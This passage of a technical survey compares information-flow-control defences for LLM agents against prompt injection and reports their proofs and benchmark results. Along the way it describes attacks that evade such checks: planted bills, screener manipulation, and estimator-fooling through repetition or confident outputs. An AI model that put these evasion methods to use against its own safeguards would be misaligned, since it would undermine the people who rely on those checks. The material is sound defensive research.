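This rule has an awkward consequence for short answers. A programmer might want to check that an answer is on the list of components and endorse it only if it is. But that check reads untrusted data, so the interpreter's label becomes U inside the branch, and the endorsement does nothing. Garby and colleagues reverse the order. In Python-like code, their solution is:

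```
copy = endorse(answer)
if copy in COMPONENTS:
    component = copy
else:
    component = answer
```

The program first endorses a copy of the answer, and uses that copy only if it is on the list of allowed answers. Any other answer stays untrusted, so a later check can still block it. The list has to be fixed in the code, since an attacker who could add to it could get any text endorsed. With *n* answers on the list, each endorsement should let through at most log₂ *n* bits, but Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of that limit to future work.

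One careless endorsement can also re-enable others. Suppose a program endorses a ticket's full text by mistake and then includes it in a conversation where the model writes more code. The conversation now counts as trusted, so the new code runs with the label T. If text in the ticket leads the model to add further endorsements, they will work. Garby and colleagues propose permanently marking every endorsed value and using a version of `endorse` that stops the program if it receives a marked value. Existing policies would then have to specify whether they accept marked values.

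### What the theorem covers

Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, to check their proof that `endorse` can't leak secrets. The theorem compares two starting states that differ only in their secrets. An observer sees all the public results, whether trusted or untrusted. Because a model's replies are random, the observer sees each result *q* with some probability, *μ*(*q*) from one state and *ν*(*q*) from the other. According to the theorem, there is a single function *ω* such that

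*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ *ω*(*q*) ≤ 1.

If the program always finishes, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω*, and the secrets make no difference to what the observer sees. If some runs never finish, or a failed label check stops them, the secrets can make a small difference. For example, if 2% of runs stop early from either state, the probability of any public result can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

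The confidentiality guarantee holds whatever the program endorses. Suppose the quarantined model reads a customer's order along with the ticket before it picks a component. Its answer has the label (U, support staff). Endorsing the answer changes the label to (T, support staff), which leaves the permitted readers unchanged, so a check on readers will still stop the agent from posting the answer publicly.

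Integrity has no matching guarantee. A program that endorses an account number from a file can send money to an attacker without violating the theorem. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the calculus stops a planner from endorsing too freely. A plan with no endorsements has to comply with the tools' policies even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it.

Both guarantees hold only if tool developers label data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action. The calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, so it doesn't model live external services.

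### RANDORI's rehearsals

RANDORI, the agent from Garby and colleagues, rehearses in a simulated world where the payment tool does nothing and the file reader always returns the same placeholder sentence. The model writes the final program, including any endorsements, before it has read anything untrusted, so the endorsements take effect. For example, the payment tool requires a trusted recipient, so the program can have the quarantined model extract an account number from a bill and then endorse the number.

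Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks, three models and three repetitions, for 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 on a task in which the agent must read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

The overall failure rate of 0.15% understates the risk, because in 873 of the runs a plan written in advance should stop the attack with or without endorsement. The attacker could have exploited the plan as written only in the other 423. The task and attack that failed were run three times per model, and GPT-5.2 paid the attacker in two of its three runs.

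Better resistance to injection wouldn't necessarily help, because a false bill doesn't have to contain a suspicious command. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of AgentDojo's attacks in 160 undefended workspace runs, compared with a 31% rate for GPT-4o. But the user has asked the agent to pay whatever the file says, so even a model that ignores every injected instruction may pay a false bill.

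RANDORI also provides little evidence for bounded answers, because the values it endorses in these tasks are account numbers and amounts, and a fixed list of allowed values would exclude the ones the agent needs. Garby and colleagues instead justify these endorsements by the user's request, because a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. That is reasonable if the user knows who can edit the file, but in the successful attacks the contents weren't what the user expected.

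### Who decides that an answer is trusted?

*SPA* avoids the problem by never endorsing a quarantined model's answer, so the answer keeps the labels of everything the model read. If a plan uses an untrusted yes or no to decide whether to issue a refund, SPA treats both branches as untrusted and rejects the whole plan before running any of it.

This is safe, but the agent completes fewer tasks. SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used untrusted results in more trusted actions. Endorsing short answers would probably recover only part of the 24-point loss, since many tasks need longer values such as account numbers.

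APPA, the recovery system from Kravchenko and colleagues, separates checking an answer's form from deciding to trust it. Before reading the untrusted page in a temporary branch of the conversation, the agent fixes the format of the answer that the branch may return. A validator called `attest-schema` then checks the answer against that format. It accepts booleans, integers within a range, decimals with a set precision, choices from a closed list, and lists or records of limited size. It rejects free text, unbounded numbers and open-ended lists.

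The validator limits how much the branch can send back but doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a manipulated model can still return any false value that the validator accepts. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the decision to trust the answer to whoever deploys the system. That decision becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Unless the deployer decides to trust the answer, it remains untrusted. Passing the validator doesn't make an answer public either, since even a choice from a short list can reveal something about a secret.

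In this version of the support example, the branch returns a ticket number, a severity level and a component, and the main session stays trusted. A false component could still send the ticket to the wrong team. But the agent can't issue a refund based on these answers alone, because the refund tool requires a manager's approval for that exact call.

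## Can taint be narrowed to what influenced the output?

The support agent's refund may not depend on the ticket, but the context label taints it anyway. Security researchers call this label creep. Several systems try to reduce it by working out which inputs an output depended on and keeping only those inputs' labels.

A program can narrow taint in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can remove the untrusted text from the history and have the model produce the output again, so the new output can't depend on the removed text. Or it can keep the original output and estimate how much the untrusted text influenced it. If that estimate is wrong, an attacker's instruction gets a trusted label.

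### Regenerating from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use removal. Their program takes four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt *x* using the full set of documents *C*, which gives an output *y*.
2. The program looks for a lower label *L* such that the documents at or below *L* support *y* almost as well as the full set does.
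3. The model answers again using only those documents, which gives a new output *y*′.
4. The program discards *y* and returns *y*′ with the label *L*.

Step 2 measures support by perplexity (PP), which is 1 divided by the average probability the model gives to each token of *y*, using the geometric mean. If *C*ₗ is the smaller set of documents, the program accepts it when

PP(*y* | *x*, *C*ₗ) − PP(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ *λ*,

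where *λ* is a tolerance. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, and the model gives each token of a refund request a probability of 0.8 with the ticket and 0.7 without it. The perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43, so the program drops the ticket. If the probability fell to 0.6, the perplexity would be 1.67 and the program would keep the ticket and its taint.

This search can make mistakes, and an attacker can mislead it. But if the program wrongly drops the ticket, the model writes the refund request without having read the ticket. The request may be worse, but it contains nothing the ticket's author wrote.

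Regeneration also makes reassuring evidence, such as a manager's note, useful in a way it isn't under the ordinary rules. If the note repeats the order number from the ticket, the model can produce the refund request from the note alone, and the request is then trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a trusted source endorsing information by repeating it.

They also point out that the search is unnecessary when the program knows in advance which label the output needs. A refund always needs a trusted label, so the company could leave out the ticket every time. The search helps when nobody yet knows how the output will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward.

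### Two variants and their results

In the first variant, the documents are part of the prompt. The second uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which keeps the documents out of the prompt and mixes two predictions:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *C*) = *γ* *p*₁(*y* | *x*, *C*) + (1 − *γ*) *p*₂(*y* | *x*).

Here *p*₁ comes from looking up similar passages in the documents, *p*₂ comes from the model alone, and *γ* sets the balance between them. Dropping a document changes only *p*₁, so this variant needs one extra model call per query, while the first variant may need a call for every candidate label.

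Siddiqui and colleagues compared both variants with introspection, which means asking the model which documents it used. Their hardest test had 14 documents of invented personal data for each question, each with its own label. The program had to find every minimal set of documents that could answer the question, out of about 16,000 possible sets. These are the shares of questions it got exactly right with two sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023:

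| Method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour model | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Introspection | 1.6% | 12.7% |

They used only the first variant in the other two tests. One test had 3,465 questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, and the label could be lowered for 647 of the questions. The smaller model lowered it correctly for 57% of these and the larger model for 39%. Of the labels that the smaller model lowered, 23% left out an article that the answer needed. Regeneration kept those answers safe but may have made them less accurate.

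The last test had 40 agent conversations, and in 20 of them the trusted sources were enough. The program lowered the label in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, compared with 9 and 16 for introspection. The regenerated answers were about as close to the reference answers as the originals. In the other 20 conversations, the agent needed the untrusted source, and regenerating without it made the answers much worse. So this method can't lower the label for an agent whose next action depends on the ticket.

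None of these tests included attacks. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text that keeps the label from improving. That would block the support agent from issuing a refund.

### RTBAS and its screeners

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies removal to tool calls. Before each step, a screener reads the whole history and marks the parts the next step needs. The program joins the labels of those parts into a label ℓ, then blanks out every message whose label is not at or below ℓ. The model chooses its next tool call from what remains, and the call gets the label ℓ. If the call breaks the policy, the program prompts the user.

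If the screener works well, the support agent's session looks like this:

| Next call | What the screener marks | What the program hides | Label of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the component | The request and the ticket | Nothing | (U, everyone) |
| Look up the order | The request | The ticket and the tool's confirmation | (T, everyone) |
| Refund the order | The request and the order | The ticket and the tool's confirmation | (T, support staff) |

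The refund passes the integrity check even though the agent has read the ticket. The order is trusted too, because the ticket didn't influence the call that fetched it. The ticket stays in the stored history, so the program can show it to the model again later. RTBAS therefore gives each step its own label instead of clearing the session's taint.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to pick out the parts of the history that matter. The other has the agent draft its next message, then uses a small open model to measure the attention from the draft to each part of the history. A small neural network uses these measurements to decide whether each part matters. The network was right 81% of the time on held-out data, but its training cases came from AgentDojo, the benchmark they then used to evaluate the whole system.

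Across 629 test cases with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one other case, text written by the user contained a possible injection, but RTBAS didn't track it because the text carried a trusted label.

| | Language-model screener | Attention screener |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of completed tasks without attacks | 10% | 7.4% |
| Loss of completed tasks under attack | Less than 1% | 3% |
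| Slack tasks completed without attacks | 22% | 33% |
| Cost per banking task (1.5 cents undefended) | 3.2 cents | 2.8 cents |

Slack was affected most because many of its tasks require the agent to read a website and act on it. The program skipped every call that broke the policy instead of asking a user, so these figures have the imbalance that Kolluri and colleagues criticised. RTBAS would probably complete more tasks if a user could approve those calls.

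### Who chooses what to hide?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the program hides whatever the label doesn't cover. This keeps the ticket's words away from the model. But the screener has read the ticket, so the ticket's author may be able to influence what else the program hides.

Suppose the refund tool needs only an order number, which the staff member supplied. The agent has looked up the private payment history, which shows that the company already refunded this order. Text in the ticket causes the screener to mark only the staff member's request as relevant. The program then hides the payment history along with the ticket, so the model requests a second refund, and that request carries the label (T, everyone).

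This attack is hypothetical, and the attacker can only choose among trusted versions of the history. With two possible sets of readers, that choice carries one bit, which can be enough to cause a bad refund. Under the rule that Garby and colleagues use, a decision based on untrusted data is itself untrusted, so the refund request would be labelled U. A company could avoid the problem by dropping the screener for refunds and always hiding only the untrusted messages.

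### Labels for single memories and arguments

Other systems label pieces smaller than a whole message. *AgentKernel* labels individual memory items. It splits the conversation by source, extracts the items worth remembering and decides which sources support each one. It then searches for the lowest label that still supports the item, with a tolerance *λ* as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method.

However, the procedure never regenerates the item. The model wrote the text after reading the whole conversation, so a low label is reliable only if the estimate of which sources influenced the text is correct. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that an attacker could blur the boundaries between sources and get a label that is too low. It gives up "a bounded amount of soundness" to make memory more usable, but its security analysis doesn't specify how large that amount is.

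As a backstop, AgentKernel separately limits the files and network addresses each tool can reach. This would stop a refund tool from sending data to an unknown server, but not from issuing a fraudulent refund, because the tool has to reach the payment service for genuine refunds too.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, label each argument of a tool call, so that a web page can supply an email's text but not its recipient. Their system, PACT, sets a highest permitted label *M*ᵢ for each argument *v*ᵢ and allows the call only if

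ℓ(*v*ᵢ) ⊑ *M*ᵢ for every *i*.

FIDES and CaMeL can both set different rules for different arguments, although they have been described as judging each call as a whole. PACT differs in letting the planner read untrusted text and change its plan, so it has to work out where each argument came from. It does this with text matching, fixed rules and, for unclear cases, a language model.

When Fan and colleagues gave PACT the correct sources, it completed every task in their diagnostic tests and stopped every attack. On AgentDojo, PACT had to infer the sources. With the three strongest models, it still stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time.

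Finer labels also depend on the tools that supply them. *Causality Laundering* (2026) notes that tracking fields separately gains nothing if every field of a result inherits the same label. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also records the sources of each argument, treats any unidentified source as hostile.

A value can come from a trusted source even when untrusted text led the model to choose it. Suppose the ticket says "refund the customer's largest order". The order number appears in the company's database, so text matching would trace it to a trusted source, even though the ticket's author determined which order to refund. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore tracks "provenance of influence, not only provenance of bytes".

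His system, CXI, removes the influence of untrusted text one argument at a time. For each protected argument, the model gets a fresh prompt containing only trusted information and values that trusted code has validated for that argument. Ordinary code then assembles the call, and a separate check decides whether it should happen. With an open model, the program can instead block attention to untrusted text while the model writes the argument. The strongest versions also exclude anything the model wrote under the influence of untrusted text, because it may already have summarized that text.

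In 400 coding sessions, CXI allowed no unauthorised actions, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 sessions, 73 produced output that the program couldn't parse, 61 lacked authorisation for the change, and 35 made an authorised change that didn't complete the task. Santos-Grueiro treats results from commercial models as weaker evidence because the program controls only the prompt.

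### Measuring influence without removing it

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) estimates influence by slightly changing the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measuring how much the output shifts. In the paper's example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A policy could then block the recommendation.

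Their computer-checked proof shows that GIF doesn't understate influence, but it covers only small changes to the actual prompt, and an attacker can make large ones. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a passage can determine the output even when measures of this kind are close to zero.

Here is their argument applied to a refund. Suppose the model can answer only "refund" or "decline", and a number *u* represents the ticket. The probability of "refund" is

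*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βu*)),

where *β* is how strongly the model responds to the ticket. If *β* = 20 and *u* = 1, the model is almost certain to answer "refund". The sensitivity of log *p* to *u* is *β*(1 − *p*), or about 0.00000004, so the ticket appears to have no influence. But if *u* were −1, the model would answer "decline". The more completely an attacker controls the answer, the less a small change matters. Confident answers are common too. In about a fifth of its outputs, the open model Qwen3-8B gave less than 1% probability to any alternative.

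Xu and colleagues tested several measures on cases like these. The percentages below are the chance that a measure gives a higher rank to a passage the output used than to one it didn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What an attacker could do | Measure that it weakens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model nearly certain | Small changes, as in GIF | 63% to 75% on the most confident outputs, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline |
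| Repeat a claim in several places | Removing one passage at a time | Fell from 93–97% to 54–69% after two extra copies |
| Write text that the model barely attends to until it changes | Attention | Possible in theory, but absent from 11,746 real cases of influence |

Repetition works because removing one copy leaves the others. It wouldn't work against Siddiqui and colleagues' search when the only labels are trusted and untrusted, because their program then removes all the untrusted documents together.

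### Evidence against adaptive attackers

Sightline uses a classifier trained on the model's attention. It sets its threshold from labelled examples so that it misses at most a chosen share of real influences on average. In a test on recorded AgentDojo attacks, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack passed the integrity check, but with so few calls, that result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

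The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. An attacker can violate that assumption by looking for text that the classifier misses and sending only that. Even without such a search, if each malicious ticket had an independent 1% chance of being missed, an attacker who filed 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Asking another model to judge influence has a similar weakness. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps conservative taint and adds a separate language model that compares private records with a proposed output. That model can catch paraphrases that text matching would miss, but an attacker who wrote one of the records could try to mislead it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) traces influence through paraphrases, decisions and memory, but only after the session, so it could help a company investigate a bad refund but not prevent one.

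Neither RTBAS nor Sightline reports a test against an attacker who knows how the estimator works and writes text to defeat it. Existing estimators make mistakes even without such an attacker. When Xu and colleagues reimplemented RTBAS's attention screener, it recognised only 42% to 77% of the cases in which a model had copied a planted value word for word. In RTBAS, such a miss reduces the quality of the output, because the program hides the text before the model writes its final output. In a system that kept the original output and lowered its label, the same miss would let the planted value through as trusted.

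## Can a temporary branch absorb the taint?

The support agent could read the ticket in a branch, a temporary copy of its conversation. The branch becomes tainted but the main session doesn't, and the program deletes the branch when it finishes. Nobody has to estimate how much the ticket influenced later output, because the main session's history never contains it. The risk moves to what the branch sends back and what it does while running.

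### Subcomputations in Haskell

The idea comes from LIO, a Haskell library that Stefan, Russo and colleagues presented in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (2011). An LIO program has a current label, which rises as the program reads data and limits where the program can write, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy.

LIO lets a program hold a value without reading it, by wrapping the value with its own label. The function `unlabel` opens the wrapper and joins the value's label into the current label. FIDES's variables work in much the same way, with `inspect` corresponding to `unlabel`.

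Another function, `toLabeled`, runs part of a program separately. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012), an extended version of the paper, sets out its conditions. The programmer supplies a label ℓ and a computation:

1. The library checks that ℓ(current) ⊑ ℓ.
2. It runs the computation, which may raise the current label.
3. It checks that the raised label is still no higher than ℓ.
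4. It restores the old current label and returns the result in a wrapper labelled ℓ.

Stefan and colleagues give the example of a web application for reviewing conference papers. To change a paper's abstract, the program has to fetch the stored paper, merge in the new text and save the result. Fetching the paper raises the current label, so the program can no longer write to less sensitive places, even for work unrelated to the paper. If the update runs inside `toLabeled`, the current label goes back down afterwards.

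This isn't declassification, because ℓ is at least as high as the label of everything the computation read. If the program later unwraps the result, it gets the taint it had avoided.

The programmer has to choose ℓ before the computation runs. Any code may look at the label on a wrapper without raising its own label, so a label that depended on what the computation had read could itself reveal a secret.

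A subcomputation can also leak information by never finishing. In one example, a malicious plugin reads a confidential review and loops forever if the text matches a guess, so anyone who sees the program hang learns that the guess was right. LIO can prevent this with a clearance, an upper limit on the current label that stops the plugin from reading the review. An error that escapes from a subcomputation also reveals something about what happened inside, so in a later version, Stefan and colleagues stop errors at the boundary of `toLabeled`.

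### `fork` and `clear` in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations with a model. Their LLMbda calculus has two operations for it:

- `fork` saves the current conversation and its label, runs some code, restores the saved conversation and returns the code's result.
- `clear` empties the current conversation and resets its label to the interpreter's label, the one for the decisions that led to this line.

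A forked conversation keeps the history from before the fork. In one example, a program gives the model detailed instructions for extracting British postcodes, then forks the conversation three times, once for each of three addresses. Each fork inherits the instructions but doesn't contain the other two addresses.

A program that forks and then clears gets a quarantined model. In Python-like code, the support agent's question about the ticket would be:

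```
with fork():
    clear()
    answer = ask("Which component does this concern?", ticket)
```

The answer keeps the label (U, everyone) when it leaves the fork. The main conversation's label rises as usual, but only when the program adds the answer to that conversation. A fork therefore never removes taint, and the calculus's noninterference theorem covers every program that uses one. CaMeL and FIDES build the split between two models into their design, whereas an LLMbda program can create one wherever needed.

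The interpreter also restricts `clear`. For example, it stops a program that would wipe a trusted conversation only if the ticket contained a certain word. Otherwise, the ticket would determine whether the staff member's instructions were still there, yet the conversation would count as trusted.

### APPA's check before a call

Kravchenko and colleagues adapted LIO's subcomputations for APPA, which works with an ordinary agent loop and opens branches only when the agent requests them.

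Before each tool call runs, APPA joins the context label ℓ with the label *d* that the tool is declared to contribute, then checks trust and permitted readers against the result, ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ *d*.

The check also covers the task's history. A policy can require an earlier action, such as logging a legal review before sending contract terms to a client, or forbid repeating an action. It can also require someone's approval for a particular tool.

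If ℓ′ is higher than ℓ, the call would remove some of the session's permissions, and APPA doesn't run it until the agent explicitly accepts the higher label. An agent about to open a stranger's ticket therefore learns what the session would lose while it can still open the ticket in a branch. A manipulated model could also accept the higher label, but this would give an attacker no new permissions, because raising the label only removes them.

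### The check on the returned value

A tool can return something its declaration didn't mention. For example, the order tool might declare that it returns data for support staff, then return a note that only managers may read. APPA therefore checks the actual result before adding it to the session's history. The tool has already run by then, so the check protects the history but can't stop the tool's external actions.

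Many tools have no declared label. APPA marks their results as unknown instead of assuming they are trusted or untrusted. The session can continue until a call depends on the missing label. A cast, which is a procedure the company has registered in advance, then assigns a label within a fixed limit. If no cast is suitable, the call fails.

This lets a company start using APPA before it has labelled every tool. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that doing so is as safe as labelling everything at the start, provided no cast assigns a label lower than the correct one. If a cast does assign too low a label, the fixed limit bounds the size of the error.

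### Why a branch inherits the parent's label

When an agent opens a branch, APPA copies the conversation so far into it. The branch also starts with the main session's label:

ℓ(branch) = ℓ(main).

From then on, anything the branch reads raises only the branch's label.

Suppose the support agent has looked up the customer's order, so that the main session has the label (T, support staff), and then opens a branch labelled (T, everyone). The branch's history would still contain the order, but its label would allow the agent to post the order publicly. An agent could release any secret in its history this way. Making the branch inherit the main session's label prevents this.

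If the main session has already read the ticket, every branch it opens starts out tainted, and a branch can't remove taint that is already in the main session. To keep the taint out, the agent has to open the branch before it reads the ticket.

LLMbda's quarantined model doesn't inherit the conversation's label, because `clear` has removed the conversation. The model starts with no secrets to leak, but the program has to put everything the model needs into the prompt. An APPA branch keeps the user's request and all the earlier work in its context, which helps with a long investigation. But that context also includes all the main session's private data, so if an attacker takes control of the branch, only the checks on its tool calls can stop the attacker from getting that data.

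Branches are also harder to add than the checks. A gateway between the agent and its tools can run both checks, but it can't create a branch because it doesn't control which messages the model reads. To add branches, a company needs to change the agent's program or put a proxy in front of the model.

### Three ways out of a branch

A branch can end in one of three ways:

| Exit | What the main session receives | Its label afterwards |
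|---|---|---|
| Abandon the branch | Nothing | ℓ |
| Return a labelled value *v* | *v* | ℓ ⊔ ℓ(*v*), once the agent accepts any rise |
| Return a cleaned or validated value *w* | *w* | ℓ ⊔ ℓ(*w*), where the company's policy sets ℓ(*w*) |

Abandoning a branch leaves the main session's label unchanged, but the agent learns nothing from the ticket. If the branch returns an ordinary value, that value taints the main session just as reading the ticket there would have.

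Only a cleaned or validated value can bring information back without its original taint. APPA uses sanitisers and validators for this. A sanitiser rewrites the value, for example by removing personal details from an employee's record. The validator `attest-schema` checks only that an answer has the agreed format, so the company still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that nothing a branch reads can change the main session's label while the branch is running. They also prove that an agent can't get around a check by reading in a branch and sending from the main session. If a returned value's label would block a later call, the main session's label will block that call too, since ℓ(*v*) ⊑ ℓ ⊔ ℓ(*v*).

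### What can unblock a call

Because reading can only raise the context label, no amount of further reading unblocks a call that failed for lack of trust or because a recipient may not read the data. APPA's recovery theorem combines this result with a list of everything else that can change the outcome. Which of these helps depends on why APPA blocked the call:

| Reason for the block | What can clear it |
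|---|---|
| The session is too untrusted, or a recipient may not read the data | Approval of that exact call, or a registered procedure that cleans or labels the data |
| The agent hasn't completed a required earlier step | Completing the step, or an approved exception |
| The agent has already taken an action that it may take only once | An approved exception |
| The call would raise the context label | Accepting the rise, or making the call in a branch |

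A branch appears only in the last row because it helps only before the session becomes tainted. Nothing in the table lowers the context label. An approval lets one call through without changing the label, and a sanitiser works only if the session receives the cleaned data instead of the original. After a block, APPA recovers by finding another way to perform the action, and it never relabels a tainted history as clean.

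The program searches for these routes automatically. It treats each combination of a label and a set of completed actions as a state, and searches the states that the company's registered tools and procedures can reach. The number of states is finite, so the search always ends, and it finds a route if one exists. It doesn't cover changes outside the policy, such as an administrator giving somebody new access to a file.

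Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to read an internal customer ticket and then file a public GitHub issue. Reading the ticket in the main session would restrict the audience to employees, so the agent could not file the public issue. APPA lets the agent either accept that restriction or read the ticket in a branch that returns a cleaned or validated result. APPA calls the option the agent chooses a remedy plan.

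### The support ticket in a branch

In this version of the support task, the company has decided to trust an answer that gives a ticket number, a severity level and a component in the agreed format.

| Step | Event | Main session's label | Branch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff member makes the request | (T, everyone) | |
| 2 | The agent opens a branch and fixes the format of the answer | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
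| 3 | The branch reads the ticket | (T, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| 4 | The branch returns the validated answer, and APPA discards its history | (T, everyone) | |
| 5 | The main session sets the component | (T, everyone) | |
| 6 | The main session accepts a rise and looks up the order | (T, support staff) | |
| 7 | The main session requests the refund | (T, support staff) | |

The refund at step 7 passes the integrity check, although the company may still require a manager's approval. A refund attempted from the branch at step 3 would have failed the check because the branch was tainted.

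Suppose the company doesn't want to trust the answer. The value returned at step 4 would then have the label (U, everyone), and the refund would fail if the main session accepted that value. But the company allows the agent to set the component in any context, so the agent can set it in the branch before abandoning the branch. The main session never receives the choice of component and doesn't need it to issue the refund.

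The branch can also use tools, unlike a quarantined model. If the ticket links to an error log or an earlier ticket, the branch can open it and continue the investigation. But an instruction planted in any of these pages can trigger any call that the policy allows in a tainted session.

### How Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA

The August 2026 version of the APPA paper uses two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks based on the top risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. Ten tasks involve poisoned memory, six involve attempts to hijack the agent's decisions and eight involve attempts to steal data.

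Kravchenko and colleagues built the other benchmark, Bench-Corp, to exercise APPA's mechanisms. It has 20 office scenarios with several steps each, so taint from one step can block the next. Three of them show why branches might help:

- The agent replies to a public forum thread about a software fault, then files a change request in an internal tracker.
- It checks an employee's confidential record, then emails a routine update to the whole company.
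- It reads several employees' performance reviews and sends each person only their own. In a single session, the set of permitted readers would shrink with every review.

They ran each of the 44 tasks five times for every combination of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), two system prompts and five setups. Of the resulting 6,600 episodes, 1,320 used APPA with its full policy. One prompt was ordinary, and the other, called "chaos", encouraged the model to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. The chaos prompt matters because current models resist many standard attacks even without an added defence. With no added defence, attacks on AgentThreatBench succeeded in 12% to 14% of episodes under the ordinary prompt and 40% to 67% under the chaos prompt.

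Scoring programs checked what had happened, such as which emails the agent had delivered and which records it had changed. A blocked attempt didn't count as a successful attack.

Two setups used the FIDES mechanisms from Microsoft's Agent Framework. One tracked labels and checked calls, and the other also hid untrusted results and used a quarantined model. The remaining setups had no effective policy and served as controls. Each range below covers all three models and both prompts.

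| Setup | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES, tracking only | 55.8–74.2% | 0–30.8% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, with hiding | 24.2–74.2% | 0–25.0% | 36–46% | 27–35% |
| Controls | 82.5–97.5% | 2.5–69.2% | 87–94% | 26–45% |

### How much the results show

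No attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 APPA episodes, and the controls show that the attacks could work. But the episodes repeat only 44 task designs. If each design counts as one observation, zero failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The chaos prompt also simulates a gullible model, not an attacker who knows the policy and looks for a harmful answer in the permitted format.

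The comparison is weak evidence against FIDES. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients, required approvals and actions that may happen only once. On Bench-Corp, attacks succeeded against the FIDES setups about as often as against the controls, which suggests the policies didn't address those attacks. In a separate test with 30 authorised and 30 unauthorised deliveries, both FIDES setups blocked all 60 because their policies couldn't tie each record to its own audience. APPA blocked the 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of the 30 authorised ones.

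APPA's effect on task completion also depends on the benchmark. On Bench-Corp, it completed almost as many tasks as the same system with a permissive policy. On AgentThreatBench, its completion rate was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no added defence.

Much of that loss came from the memory tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory episodes, while FIDES with tracking only completed all 150. But that FIDES setup didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of the 150 memory attacks succeeded against it under the chaos prompt.

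Some of APPA's failures were scoring problems. In three of the ten memory tasks, its typed answer was usually correct but lacked an exact phrase that the scoring program required. These tasks account for roughly half of the missed memory episodes. They also show a limit of validated answers, because a branch that may return only numbers and choices from a list can't pass on a sentence the user needs.

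The best evidence for branches comes from removing them. Kravchenko and colleagues repeated Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, 200 episodes at a time, and took away one part of the recovery system in each run:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without remedy plans | 35.0% | 0% |

The checks alone stopped these attacks, and branches and remedy plans let the agent finish its work afterwards. The losses from removing branches and from removing remedy plans overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The full system also ran at a different time from the other versions. The 31.5-point loss without branches comes from scenarios that the system's developers wrote to test it, so ordinary office work may need branches less often.

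### What a branch doesn't undo

Discarding a branch deletes its messages but doesn't reverse its actions. If the support agent's branch files the ticket under the wrong component or posts a reply, abandoning the branch doesn't undo that. A tainted branch therefore needs a policy as strict as the one for any other tainted session.

APPA keeps one log of completed actions for the main session and all its branches. One Bench-Corp scenario allows an agent to email a release code only once. If a branch sends the email and the agent then abandons that branch, the log still contains the email, so the main session can't send it again.

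The log contains only what the tools report, though. If a payment service issues a refund but the connection fails before the service confirms it, the log won't show the refund and the agent could issue a second one. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend checking the real outcome afterwards or using an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

A shared log also gives a branch some influence over the main session. In another scenario, a branch reviews a confidential personnel file and records that the review is complete. The main session can then send a notice to the whole company without ever reading the file. But a stranger's text could lead a branch that has read it to record a review it hadn't done properly. APPA's theorem about branches covers labels and approvals, so it doesn't rule this out. A company can avoid the problem by making sure that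 no action open to tainted branches unlocks a more powerful one.

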